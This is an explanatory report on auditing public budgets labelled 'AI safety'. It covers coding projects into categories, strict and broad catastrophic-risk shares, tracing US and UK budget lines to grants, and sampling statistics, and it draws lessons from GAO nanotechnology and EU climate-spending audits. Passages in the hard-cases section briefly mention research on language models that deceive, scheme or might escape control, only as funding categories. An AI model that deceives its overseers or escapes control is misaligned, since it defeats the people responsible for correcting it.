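# What public budgets labelled AI safety actually fund

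## Safety labels and the kinds of work they cover

Governments fund artificial intelligence (AI) work under headings such as "AI safety", "trustworthy AI", "responsible AI" and "AI security". Some of this work concerns very large harms from advanced systems, such as a system that its developers can no longer correct or stop, or one that helps somebody build a biological weapon. Other work under the same headings deals with biased hiring software, image recognition that fails in fog, data theft, technical standards, or small firms that have not yet started to use AI. A heading alone does not show how much money goes to each kind of work.

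In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists sorted a sample of computing grants made from 2018 to 2022 by the US National Science Foundation, which funds academic research. It looked for four kinds of "trustworthy AI" research: interpretability (how a model reaches its outputs), robustness (whether it copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs), fairness and privacy. By 2022 privacy was the largest of the four. An algorithm that lets a model learn without private data counts as trustworthy AI research but does little against AI-assisted weapons, so treating the whole trustworthy AI total as a catastrophic-risk budget would overstate spending on those risks.

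This report uses "safety label" for any such heading under which a government announces or books AI money. Governments have ordinary reasons to make these labels broad. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists safety, reliability, privacy and the control of harmful bias among the properties of trustworthy AI, and an agency that wants all of them can run one programme instead of several. The Federation of American Scientists notes that terms like "trustworthy" and "safe" AI have no precise definition, even though a good deal of official research strategy relies on them. Broad terms also attract support. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that a broad meaning of AI safety brings more people into the field and may bring more funding, while a meaning tied to human extinction puts off those who doubt the forecasts. The paper is about researchers,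 but a minister who has to get a budget through a legislature presumably has the same incentive to use broad terms.

### Seven categories

Coding means assigning each project or budget line to a category by written rules. The basic rule here is to use the main purpose that the funder or the researchers state in writing and ignore side benefits. Aid statisticians have done this for years. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for officials who classify aid spending, counts a project as climate adaptation if it aims to help a health service cope with the extra disease that climate change brings. It excludes a project that treats the same diseases without reference to climate, even though that project may prove useful in a warmer world.

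Purpose is a better basis for classifying projects than effect, because the purpose is already written down when the award is made, while the effects of research take years to appear and may be impossible to trace. However, applicants know what funders like to read, so a coder needs to look at the planned work as well as the stated purpose.

| Category | The main stated purpose is to... | Example |
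|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk work | prevent, detect or measure loss of control, help with mass-casualty weapons, or large-scale cyberattack | A test of whether a model can guide a novice towards a dangerous pathogen |
| General reliability and robustness | make AI systems perform as intended, or understand in general how they work | Training data that steer a vision model away from spurious patterns |
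| Security of AI systems and cybersecurity | protect models, data or networks from attackers | A defence against the theft of a hospital's diagnostic model |
| Fairness, privacy and transparency | protect people from discrimination, exposure of personal data, or hidden and unexplained uses of AI | A method for removing gender bias from a hiring model |
| Standards and measurement | produce definitions, test methods or guidance for many users | A common procedure for reporting error rates |
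| Adoption support | get firms and public bodies to use AI | Vouchers for a small firm's first AI tools |
| Administration and computing | run a programme, or supply machines that serve no single project | Office salaries; a shared computing cluster |

Some projects fit two rows because the first four rows describe a harm or failure and the last three describe a function. These projects go in the row for the harm or failure. For example, a standard procedure for testing whether models help with weapons counts as catastrophic-risk work, even if a standards body writes it. Likewise, computers bought for one project go in that project's row, and only shared clusters go in the last row.

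None of this ranks the rows by value. A government may have excellent reasons to spend more on privacy than on loss of control.

### Strict and broad shares

The strict share of a labelled budget is the part whose main stated purpose is catastrophic-risk work. The broad share adds work that could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk but has another main purpose. For example, a government's $100 million "AI safety" programme might spend $8 million on testing models for weapons and cyberattack skills, $27 million on making large language models more reliable, $25 million on fairness and privacy, $20 million on training firms to use AI, and $20 million on standards and running costs. The strict share would be 8 per cent. If all the reliability work could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk, the broad share would be 35 per cent.

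A generous coder could interpret "plausibly" loosely enough to include nearly the whole programme, for example by arguing that better-trained firms might notice a dangerous model sooner. To prevent this, the coder should write one sentence explaining how the work would reduce catastrophic risk, based on something in the project's own documents. If the explanation needs two or three further assumptions, the coder should leave the project out of the broad share.

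An auditor needs both figures because each is misleading alone. The strict share leaves out methods developed for everyday reliability that others later apply to dangerous systems. The broad share includes much work that would exist even if nobody had ever worried about catastrophe.

Wide and narrow definitions of AI safety can classify the same research papers very differently. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a wide definition that includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses a narrow one, centred on misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Both collections include 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* classes as safety. Only 27.3 per cent of these count as safety under the narrow definition.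 Another 31.0 per cent count as reliability research and 32.1 per cent as general machine learning, partly because authors use safety vocabulary in some other technical sense. Including the reliability papers would raise the safety share to about 58 per cent.

Those are counts of papers, not of spending. Even under the narrow definition, most safety research does not have one of the best-known catastrophic dangers as its main subject. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed in their full collection, 28 (1.3 per cent) were mainly about the control of AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. That share probably understates the work going on, because the collection covers the main tracks of ten conferences and excludes the preprints and industry reports in which many such evaluations appear.

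### Hard cases

The coding of interpretability affects the totals more than any other coding decision. Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety research when it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models, and as ethics when it explains a decision to the people affected. This rule covers 761 of their 2,182 safety papers, about a third. It is too broad for a strict share. A grant to detect deception inside a language model is catastrophic-risk work if its stated reason is that a deceptive model might escape control. A grant to learn how neural networks represent shapes goes under general reliability and may count toward the broad share. The Federation of American Scientists' own example of interpretability is a project to find out which features of a résumé raise its score with a ranking algorithm. That project belongs under fairness, privacy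 and transparency, and it is hard to explain in one sentence how it would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Research on making self-driving cars robust is safety work in the ordinary sense, because crashes kill people. But each crash kills only a few, and by none of the three routes that define catastrophic-risk work, so the research counts as general reliability. Whether it also counts toward the broad share depends on the method. A technique that lets any neural network flag inputs unlike its training data could count if the researchers propose it for general use, but better recognition of pedestrians in fog does not. The word "catastrophic" can also mislead coders. When the Federation of American Scientists describes robustness research as a way to "mitigate catastrophic failure" in unfamiliar situations, the phrase covers any severe breakdown of a model, however many people it hurts.

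Tests of a model's cyber skills resemble cybersecurity work, but this report classifies them by the harm they address. If a government institute measures whether a model could carry out or greatly speed up large attacks, the work is catastrophic-risk work and counts towards the strict share. If a ministry tests the same skills, perhaps with identical questions, to choose a tool for defending its own network, the work is cybersecurity. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) divides the fields differently. It ties safety to reliable behaviour where no adversary is present, so a test of whether a model can help an attacker would be closer to security.

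Deepfake detection, the recognition of synthetic images, video or voices that imitate real people, is usually meant to counter fraud, sexual abuse or political deception. Work that helps the public know what is synthetic counts as transparency, and a tool that stops criminals from passing a bank's voice check counts as cybersecurity. Neither is included in the strict share. A project deserves a second look if it states that it aims to prevent a disaster, such as one set off by a faked order, but a coder should not assume that purpose when the applicant hasn't stated it.

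Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh treat it partly as a way to protect privacy by dealing with personal data that a developer should not have kept. The same technique can also remove a model's knowledge about pathogens. These uses can be separated quite clearly by purpose, since deleting personal records is privacy work and removing weapons knowledge is catastrophic-risk work. A privacy project on large language models can count toward the broad share if its method is meant to erase any kind of knowledge.

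### Projects with two purposes

Many projects have more than one purpose, and funders and researchers have handled them in incompatible ways.

The simplest way to classify work with several purposes is to count only the main one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a language model to sort papers into eight clusters, with each paper assigned to only one. Each item then counts once and the categories add up to the total, but secondary purposes are not recorded. The Federation of American Scientists recorded them separately. It found that about 10 to 15 per cent of NSF's AI computing grant money in a typical year went to work whose main purpose was a trustworthy AI direction, while about 18 per cent over the five years went to work with at least a partial focus on one.

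Dividing a project's budget by percentage records its second purpose without counting any money twice. In OECD aid statistics, officials can give a project up to ten sector codes, each with a percentage, and the percentages must sum to 100. Choosing the percentages is difficult. *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme* describes how British health research statistics split projects equally among their codes, so a project with four health codes counted as 25 per cent under each, whatever the actual relevance. Under that method, if adding a sentence about catastrophic risk to a fairness proposal earned it a second code, half the grant would be counted as catastrophic risk funding.

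The US medical research agency, the NIH, counts each project at full cost in every category it touches. In its hypothetical example, a study of depression in older men with diabetes would appear in full under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. The agency says there is no accurate and uniform way to divide the costs of one project. This method works well for measuring how much research touches diabetes, but it cannot show each category's share of the budget, since the categories overlap and do not sum to the agency's total.

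A $1 million grant that mainly funds fairness work and partly funds tests of weapons knowledge would add nothing to the catastrophic-risk row if the coder counts only main purposes, $500,000 under equal weights, and the full $1 million under the NIH's method. For a strict share, the main purpose should decide, meaning the one without which the funder would not have paid for the project. The whole fairness grant then counts toward the broad share. Weights make sense where the documents divide the money, for instance into work packages with separate budgets. If two purposes are equal and nothing divides the money, the project belongs in the broad share, with a note on how much the strict share would rise if the project were counted there instead.

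That note is useful because judgements about purpose are unreliable. Silva and Oduro had two language models judge whether safety or ethics was a side issue in a paper, one of two equal goals, or the main goal. The models agreed on whether it was more than a side issue in 85 per cent of papers, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. It was 0.89 for the cruder question of whether to keep a paper in the study. Kappa tends to fall when one answer dominates, as it did here, and a human reader who reviewed the 34 disagreements about purpose sided with the main model in 29. Even so, purpose was the study's least reliable label, and a strict share depends on that kind of label.

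### The dispute over the word

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two conceptions of the field. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. On the Safety Conception, which they defend, the field includes any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They find that the narrow usage is as old as the phrase "AI safety", and that researchers often state the broad definition but work by the narrow one.

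People who reserve the word "safety" for catastrophic risks point first to the stakes. Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that other issues would cease to matter after extinction. They also worry that broader use dilutes the term. Developers want models that make fewer errors whether or not anyone pays them for safety, so counting every gain in reliability as safety can make a neglected problem look well funded. The second argument is stronger when it comes to budgets, and it does not depend on any particular forecast about extinction.

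The ordinary sense of "safety", by contrast, supports a wide definition, since aviation safety covers even a crash that kills two people. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, while only a small share dealt directly with existential risk. Their search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which must have enlarged the robustness group, but they kept only papers whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead argue that the wide concept would do the most good, because it lets people judge every effort to prevent harm on its merits and gives researchers on bias or surveillance a voice in policy. They answer the objection that this concept covers everything by arguing that much work on legitimate power, justice and the benefits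 of AI still falls outside it.

Silva and Oduro argue that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed and has little to do with how severe the harm is. None of the 2,182 papers they classified as safety mentions Black communities in its abstract. They acknowledge that their definition classifies most research on social bias as ethics, so they also checked vocabulary and place of publication. They found racial harm described in safety terms in 3 of 254 papers on race.

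An auditor does not have to choose between the narrow and wide definitions of safety. Silva and Oduro think the narrow definition is wrong, but they measured with it anyway and kept reliability in a separate class so that readers who prefer the wide definition can add it back. A budget can be treated the same way. In the $100 million programme described earlier, the narrow definition counts only the $8 million spent on catastrophic risk as safety work, while the wide definition counts a good deal more. The rows of the table are the same under both. If anything, the disagreement over merits is a reason to publish the rows, since nobody can weigh one effort against another when their costs are combined under a single heading.

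The arrangement is not perfectly neutral, because computing a strict share for catastrophic-risk work singles out one row. A reader who cares most about discrimination could use the same coding to compute a strict share for fairness. "Catastrophic" here refers to three routes to harm and does not imply that harms by other routes are small.

### Two labelling errors

A label can go wrong by covering too much or by missing something, and the two errors need different checks.

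A familiar error is to count spending as safety work because of its label. For example, a ministry may book training in AI tools under "safe and responsible AI", and a reader may later cite the sum as spending on catastrophic risk. Relabelling an existing programme without changing the work to match produces the same error. Governments that code their own spending are liable to make it. *OECD and climate finance* describes countries' reports of their climate aid as very prone to marking projects as climate projects too freely. Requiring an explicit objective helps, and Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* credits that requirement with helping to guard against counting projects that only take climate into account along the way. But the requirement will not catch applicants who state the objective only to qualify, and marking a whole project can still count unrelated parts of it. The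 OECD itself warns that its climate markers do not track exact amounts.

Safety-related work without the label is harder to find because it lies outside the budget being examined. A defence ministry may test AI-assisted cyberattack under a heading for military research, or a general computing grant may pay for work on keeping AI agents under human control. The Federation of American Scientists found a similar pattern in NSF funding for trustworthy AI. Programmes devoted to it received around $20 million a year, about 2.5 per cent of the nearly $800 million that NSF spent on AI research and development. The Federation's sample of individual grants from one NSF directorate put the proportion at 10 to 15 per cent. The $800 million covered the whole agency, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a count of named programmes would evidently have missed most of the work.

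Finding unlabelled work means searching by subject, but subject words also mislead. "Alignment" can mean matching two images, and "bias" can be a term in statistics. Silva and Oduro therefore began with a screen that kept doubtful papers, then read the candidates more closely. Of the 3,172 papers that passed the screen as safety research, 2,182 remained after the closer reading. An auditor can use the same method on grants, though it takes some work.

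The errors also affect different claims. The claim that advocacy moved a large "AI safety" budget towards catastrophic risk depends on how much of that budget funds work on that risk. Showing that a government spends almost nothing on catastrophic risk requires looking at spending outside the label as well, because a strict share of 8 per cent covers only one programme.

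## How to trace a budget line to the projects it pays for

An auditor needs a list of projects to code, but a budget heading rarely comes with one. The auditor has to build the list by following the money from the announcement to the grants, contracts and salaries it pays for. In the United States there are eight stages to follow: the announcement, the appropriation and its explanatory statement, the agency's budget justification, its spend plan, the obligation, the award, the project abstract and the published output. Other countries have most of these stages under different names.

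### From the announcement to the law

An announcement gives a headline figure and a purpose, but often doesn't make clear how many years the money covers or how much of it is new. The figure may also be only a request, and the amount approved can differ. For fiscal year 2026, a House committee approved $12.8 billion (19 per cent) more for the commerce, justice and science agencies than the administration had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The final act became law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

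*Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) describes an appropriation as authority to commit the government to payments and to draw on the Treasury for them, usually with limits on purpose, amount and period. One appropriation account generally corresponds to one unnumbered paragraph of an act and covers many activities, according to the Government Accountability Office's *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005). The paragraph for NIST's research in the 2026 act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), provides $1,249,239,000 and does not mention AI. About a third of the money goes to projects that individual members of Congress requested.

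The AI figures are in the explanatory statement, where the appropriations committees set out how they expect agencies to divide the money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as directing "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's unit for testing AI models.

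Such a statement has less legal force than the act. According to GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), committee reports do not bind an agency when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restrictions. In 1978, for instance, the Department of Agriculture could lawfully use a lump sum for existing conservation projects because the committees' intention to fund new ones appeared only in their reports. Congress can give a table in the statement legal force by adopting it in the act, as it did in the 2026 act for $400 million of economic development aid. The act's paragraph for NIST adopts a table of members' projects but no AI figure, so the AI sums appear to be instructions rather than law.

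Agencies still have strong reasons to follow the instructions. The committees that wrote them will decide on next year's money, and Federal Budget IQ reports that an agency needs the committees' approval before it cuts a programme listed in the statement. The sums are usually a good guide to what an agency will do, but an auditor should record whether each comes from the act or only from the statement.

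### From the agency's plan to the published paper

The budget justification is the agency's case to Congress for next year's money. It is often the first document to divide an account into recognisable programmes, and it may also show past obligations and staff numbers. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, for example, lists AI on a separate line, alongside quantum science and biotechnology. But justifications tend to describe requested increases most fully, and the purpose of an increase is poor evidence of what the existing budget pays for.

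After the law passes, an agency's spend plan shows how it intends to divide the money it received. Agencies under the 2026 act had 45 days, until March 9, to send their plans to the appropriations committees. These plans would be very useful to an auditor, but agencies do not always publish them, and the plans can change.

The obligation is the first firm evidence that money has been committed to a particular use, because the agency has by then signed an agreement. The obligation date can differ from when the money is spent. An agency may obligate all of a five-year grant in the first year, while the university draws the cash over all five. The award record adds a recipient, a sum and dates, but may not show how the recipient divides the money among partners.

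The abstract should decide a project's category, since it is usually the first public text in which the researchers state a purpose. Abstracts are short, and papers and software show what the researchers went on to do. But these appear years later, and researchers may acknowledge several grants in one paper without saying what each paid for. Papers are therefore better used as a check. An auditor could compare 20 or 30 finished projects with their abstracts to see how often the work moved to another category.

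### Where to find the records

Britain and the European Union publish similar records. The British government sets spending plans for several years in a Spending Review, asks Parliament for each year's money in the Estimates, and reports what was actually spent in departmental accounts. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, lists its projects in a database called Gateway to Research. The European Commission lists EU-funded research projects in its CORDIS database.

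| Source | What it gives | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| US congressional justifications | Money, staff and planned work by programme | Seldom a full list of projects |
| USAspending | Federal grants, contracts and loans, with recipient and sum | No staff pay in the award records; descriptions often too short to code |
| NSF Award Search | An abstract, dates and a sum for each award | NSF only; a joint project can have one record per university |
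| UK Estimates and departmental accounts | The sums Parliament approved, and outturn | A small institute can vanish inside a larger line |
| UK spending and contract data | Larger payments to suppliers, and contract notices | Little about purpose; no salaries |
| Gateway to Research | Abstracts, sums and reported outputs | Grants made outside UKRI; many studentships without a sum |
| CORDIS | Objectives, partners and the EU contribution | Commission staff and much bought-in work |
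| Parliamentary answers | Figures that may appear nowhere else | Only what the question asked for; ministers can decline on grounds of cost |
| Institutes' own reports | Research plans, test results, sometimes staff numbers | The institute chooses what to publish, and rarely gives costs |

An auditor should add up the awards they find and compare the sum with the labelled total. If a programme has $100 million and the databases show $60 million in awards, the other $40 million may have gone on staff or computing, or the agency may not have committed it yet. An auditor who leaves out this uncoded money is assuming that it is split among the categories in the same proportions as the awards, which is unlikely if the agency tests models in-house and gives grants for other things.

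Government-wide summaries seldom help with the remainder. The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) has a table of 21 American agencies and their AI research priorities. Eleven agencies have an X in the row for the safety and security of AI systems. Each X means "some level of effort", which could be one small project or a large programme.

### Staff and computing inside an institute

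Grant databases miss most of the work an institute does with its own staff. In 2025 the NIST programme that includes AI, quantum science and biotechnology obligated $138.6 million. About $75.8 million of this went to pay and benefits and $11.6 million to grants, so a search of grants alone would have found about 8 per cent of the money.

Job titles can supply some of the missing information. NIST's submission lists 34 new AI posts for 2027, including five AI evaluations scientists, two senior cyber offence specialists and one AI standards architect. A cyber offence specialist in a unit that tests AI models probably tests whether the models can carry out attacks, but a reader can learn almost nothing from the title "computer scientist". Pay and benefits come to only about $5.1 million of the $16.1 million increase that NIST requested, so job titles can't explain the other two-thirds of the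 money.

Evaluation reports and papers show which subjects an institute's staff worked on. Counting them by subject gives a rough picture of its priorities, but a short note counts as much as a test that took ten people six months. Weighting each report by its number of authors helps a little. Secret work is harder to account for, because an institute may not publish its most alarming results about weapons, and the count would then understate its work on catastrophic risk.

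Spending on computing can appear under several budget headings. An institute may record machines it buys as equipment and computing it rents as services. Contract notices sometimes give the supplier and the purpose. Without that information, an auditor can divide computing spending among projects in proportion to staff, but this is a rough method because repeated tests of a large model use far more computing than writing a standard does. A range reflects that uncertainty better than a single figure. The answer to a parliamentary question about spending by research team may narrow the range.

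### Unit errors

Many bad comparisons of public budgets come from mixing units and have nothing to do with how anyone codes the projects.

Multi-year totals are easy to mistake for annual budgets. A table from the British science department, DSIT (2025), lists £60 million a year for the UK AI Security Institute over four years, a total of £240 million. Comparing that total with one year of an American agency's budget would make the institute's annual budget look four times as large as it is. DSIT also warns that the figures are a guide and may not match actual spending, partly because it can move money between years.

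The wording before a sum can make it a maximum or a minimum. GAO gives the example of a $1 million construction appropriation, of which "not to exceed" $100,000 is for renovating offices. The agency may spend up to $100,000 on offices, or nothing. "Not less than" $100,000 would set a minimum. Even a plain "for renovation of office space, $100,000" sets a maximum. In 2002 GAO applied the "not to exceed" rule to a law that let the State Department give "not more than" $34 million to the United Nations Population Fund, and concluded that the law did not require it to give anything. Read the same way, "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI means anything from zero to $10 million, though it could easily be misreported as "Congress gave CAISI $10 million".

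Appropriations and spending can differ a good deal in a single year. NIST received $51.0 million for AI in 2025 and obligated $38.2 million. For 2026 it expected to obligate $70.0 million against a new appropriation of $56.0 million, because money in this account does not expire and the agency can carry it forward. An auditor can use either appropriations or obligations, as long as they use the same measure for every year, because adding the 2025 appropriation to the 2026 obligations would count most of the carried-over money twice.

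The same sum can also legitimately appear under two headings. The Department of Justice transfers $1.5 million to NIST for work on law enforcement standards, so both agencies may include it in their totals. The National Science and Technology Council separates "core" AI research from a "crosscut" of projects whose main emphasis is something else. A project on AI for network defence could be in both the crosscut and a cybersecurity total, and adding the two would count it twice.

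Totals from different bodies may not be comparable, even when no project appears twice. GAO's *Congressional Directives* (2008) found that four agencies each defined an earmark (money that Congress sets aside for a particular purpose) differently, and that the reported totals depended on the definition. "AI safety" has at least as many definitions, so an auditor should classify the projects again under one definition instead of adding up the agencies' totals.

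### Drawing a sample and coding it

A large programme may have thousands of awards, too many to read closely, so the usual approach is to read a sample, as the Federation of American Scientists did with NSF grants. An auditor should number every award and have a computer choose some at random. Projects featured in an agency's press releases are a bad sample, because the agency picked them to fit the label. If the list of awards came from a keyword search, the results describe only the awards that use those words.

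Two people should then code each abstract without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they read 200 abstracts, and each marks 20 as catastrophic-risk work. They agree on 14 of these and disagree about 12 others, six from each reader. They have given the same answer on 94 per cent of the abstracts, which sounds excellent. But two people who each said yes to a random tenth would agree 82 per cent of the time, mostly by both saying no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

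kappa = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

The 12 disputed abstracts matter more than the kappa because the strict share of awards ranges from 7 per cent if none of them count to 13 per cent if they all do. The readers should discuss each one, or pass it to a third person, and publish the original disagreement along with the final figure. A language model could serve as one of the readers, but two similar models are a weaker check because they may make the same mistakes.

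Suppose the readers decide that 20 of the 200 abstracts qualify, or 10 per cent. Another random sample would have given a slightly different estimate, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true share. For a share p in a simple random sample of n awards, it is √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. Roughly 95 per cent of samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the true share, so the plausible range is about 6 to 14 per cent. The formula measures only sampling error, so it doesn't account for abstracts the readers coded wrongly. It also works badly when the category is very rare. If none of the 200 abstracts had qualified, it would give an error of zero, although the true share could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

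That 10 per cent is a share of awards. A budget audit needs the share of money, which means weighting each award by its size, and a few large awards then make the estimate much less certain. Suppose the programme has 1,900 grants of $100,000 and 100 grants of $2 million, and the sample contains 190 of the small grants and ten of the large ones, worth $39 million in total. Reclassifying one small grant changes the share of money by about a quarter of a percentage point, while reclassifying one large grant changes it by about five points. If grant size is unrelated to category, the 200 grants give an estimate about as precise as 36 grants of equal size would, and the standard error rises from 2.1 percentage points to about 5.

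Reading all the large grants removes most of this problem. With the same 200 readings, an auditor could code all 100 of the $2 million grants and a random 100 of the small ones. The large grants, which make up about half the money, would then have no sampling error. If a tenth of the small grants qualify, the standard error for the whole programme falls to about 1.5 percentage points.

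## Earlier audits of nanotechnology safety and climate budgets

Auditors in the United States and the European Union have checked two other labelled budgets, one for research on the risks of nanotechnology and one for climate action. In both cases, officials had written rules for what counted, and the auditors judged the published total too high.

### GAO's check of nanotechnology risk research

Nanotechnology means engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Some of the particles are small enough to enter human cells, so members of Congress wanted to know how much research was being done on whether they cause harm. The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal agencies' work in this field but has no money of its own. Each agency decides what to fund and reports its spending by category. For fiscal 2006 the initiative reported $37.7 million of research on environmental,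 health and safety risks, or 3 per cent of the $1.3 billion that agencies spent on nanotechnology. A project was supposed to count only if its primary purpose was to understand and address the technology's risks.

In GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), congressional auditors tested that figure at the five agencies responsible for 96 per cent of the money. The agencies had counted only 119 projects, so the auditors reviewed them all. Team members independently read abstracts, grant applications and similar documents. They discussed doubtful cases with agency officials and changed their judgement when the officials could support the original category.

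GAO concluded that 22 of the 119 projects were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. These projects accounted for $6.5 million of the $37 million the five agencies had reported, or about 18 per cent. NSF had funded 20 of them, worth $6.4 million, or about 30 per cent of the total it had reported as risk research. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had funded the other two. GAO accepted every project from the Environmental Protection Agency, the NIH and NIST.

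Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to reduce other hazards and did not investigate whether nanomaterials themselves are dangerous. NSF funded better water filters and ways to clean contaminated soil, and NIOSH funded sensors that detect toxic gases in workplaces. Other NSF entries were portions of the budgets of large research centres that did some work on risk.

GAO traced most of the errors to the reporting categories. Until 2004 the initiative had a category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment, and many of the 22 projects began under it. The categories introduced for 2005 included research on risks but not environmental applications, so programme managers put these projects under risk as the closest match. The managers also had no guidance on how to divide a project between categories. The White House budget office reviewed only totals, so it could not see when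 a project such as a water filter was in the wrong category.

The official figure omitted some relevant research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had no research budget, used operating funds for 15 projects between 2004 and 2007, including one on whether titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. GAO did not estimate the cost of all the missing work, so its 18 per cent figure covers only overcounting.

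### Four years later

By fiscal 2010 the reported total had risen from about $38 million to $90 million. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) reviewed 236 projects at seven agencies and found that 43, again 18 per cent, were not clearly directed mainly at risk. These projects accounted for $15.5 million of $91.4 million. "Not clearly" is a weaker finding than GAO's in 2008, so the matching percentages do not prove that the error rate stayed the same.

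NSF again had the most doubtful money, $10.0 million out of $27.1 million. Its officials told the auditors they had counted projects with some relevance to risk, even if risk was not the main subject. NIOSH counted all its nanotechnology research because the agency exists to protect workers, even though its mission includes using nanotechnology to solve safety problems. The FDA also classified projects by its mission, which covers whether drugs work as well as whether they are safe. For some projects on nanotechnology-based drugs, GAO could not tell which question the research addressed.

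The increase in funding was still real. At the five agencies in both audits, reported funding rose from $37 million to about $86 million, while the part GAO accepted rose from about $30 million to $72 million. The 2010 figures include $8 million of economic stimulus money at the NIH, but the accepted part more than doubled even without it, before adjusting for inflation. A loosely applied label can therefore overstate a budget and still show its growth fairly well, as long as officials apply it about equally loosely each year.

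GAO's recommendations had little effect. In 2008 GAO asked the White House science office for better guidance on what to report as risk research. The office broadly agreed, but no new guidance had appeared by February 2012, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. In 2012 GAO also asked for performance measures and for estimates of what the necessary research would cost. It closed those recommendations as not implemented too, after an official confirmed in 2016 that the initiative had published no such targets or estimates.

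### A stricter count of the same year

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, kept its own inventory of risk research. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, his testimony to a House committee, the group's chief science adviser graded projects by their relevance to risk (Maynard, 2008). A project was "highly relevant" if it was specifically and explicitly about effects on health, safety or the environment, or if most of its effort went to them. It was "substantially relevant" if it had another focus but a substantial and explicit bearing on risk. Two lower grades covered work such as drug research that happened to produce useful toxicity data.

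Maynard applied these grades to 246 projects in the initiative's own research strategy, published in February 2008. The initiative had put this research at $68 million for 2006, well above the $37.7 million in its budget reports. He rated only 62 projects highly relevant, and these cost about $12.8 million. One he rated marginal was a magnet laboratory with an annual budget of $28.6 million. He thought the initiative was right to list all 246, since each had some relevance, but he considered the $68 million total misleading without grades or a funding figure for each project.

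| Count for 2006 | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative's research strategy | 246 projects with at least some relevance to risk | $68 million |
| Initiative's budget report | Projects that agencies classified as mainly about risk | $37.7 million |
| GAO | Projects at five agencies that GAO agreed were mainly about risk | $30.5 million |
| Maynard, full inventory | Highly relevant projects | $20.4 million |
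| Maynard, initiative's list | Highly relevant projects | $12.8 million |

The stricter test explains only part of the $25 million gap between Maynard's lowest total and the budget report. His group's full inventory included projects missing from the initiative's list, which raised the highly relevant total to $20.4 million. GAO's corrections account for another $6.5 million. The remaining $10 million or so is probably for projects that GAO accepted and Maynard graded lower, but the two used different cost data and nobody has matched them project by project. Adding the substantially relevant projects brings the full inventory to $37.8 million, almost exactly the official figure, though the match is partly luck because the two totals contain different projects.

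Even the strict grade included a doubtful case, a NIOSH project to develop and test nanofibre filters. Judging by its title, the project uses nanotechnology to protect people from other hazards.

An incomplete list can also distort comparisons between countries. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* compared nearly $24 million of highly relevant European research with $13 million from the American initiative's list. Applying the same test to both sides was an improvement on using the official American figure of $37.7 million, which would have put the United States well ahead. But replacing the $13 million with the $20.4 million from the group's own inventory reduces Europe's lead to about 16 per cent.

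### Climate coefficients in the EU budget

The EU promised to spend at least 20 per cent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. In 2021 the European Commission reported that it had spent €216 billion, or 20.1 per cent. Most of this money came from programmes with other main purposes, such as supporting farmers or building railways. The Commission therefore multiplied each part of the budget by a coefficient of 100 per cent if it expected a significant contribution to climate goals, 40 per cent for a moderate one, and zero for little or none. A €10 million programme with a coefficient of 40 per cent adds €4 million to the climate total, even if nobody can identify which €4 million went to climate work.

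The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) kept the three coefficients but reassigned them using project samples, earlier audits and scientific studies. The auditors estimated that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion, and that the correct total was about €144 billion, or 13 per cent of the budget. They described these estimates as indicative.

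Farm spending made up more than 80 per cent of the correction. For example, the Commission took a fifth of ordinary payments to farmers and counted 40 per cent of that as climate spending, because farmers could lose money for breaking rules such as those on soil erosion. This meant that 8 per cent of the payments, or €17.5 billion, counted towards the climate total. The auditors counted none of it, saying that actual penalties were far below a fifth of payments and that 8 per cent was insignificant anyway. They also removed €4.8 billion for rural services and village renewal. Of 17 projects sampled under that heading, ten were for local roads and only two had a link to climate action.

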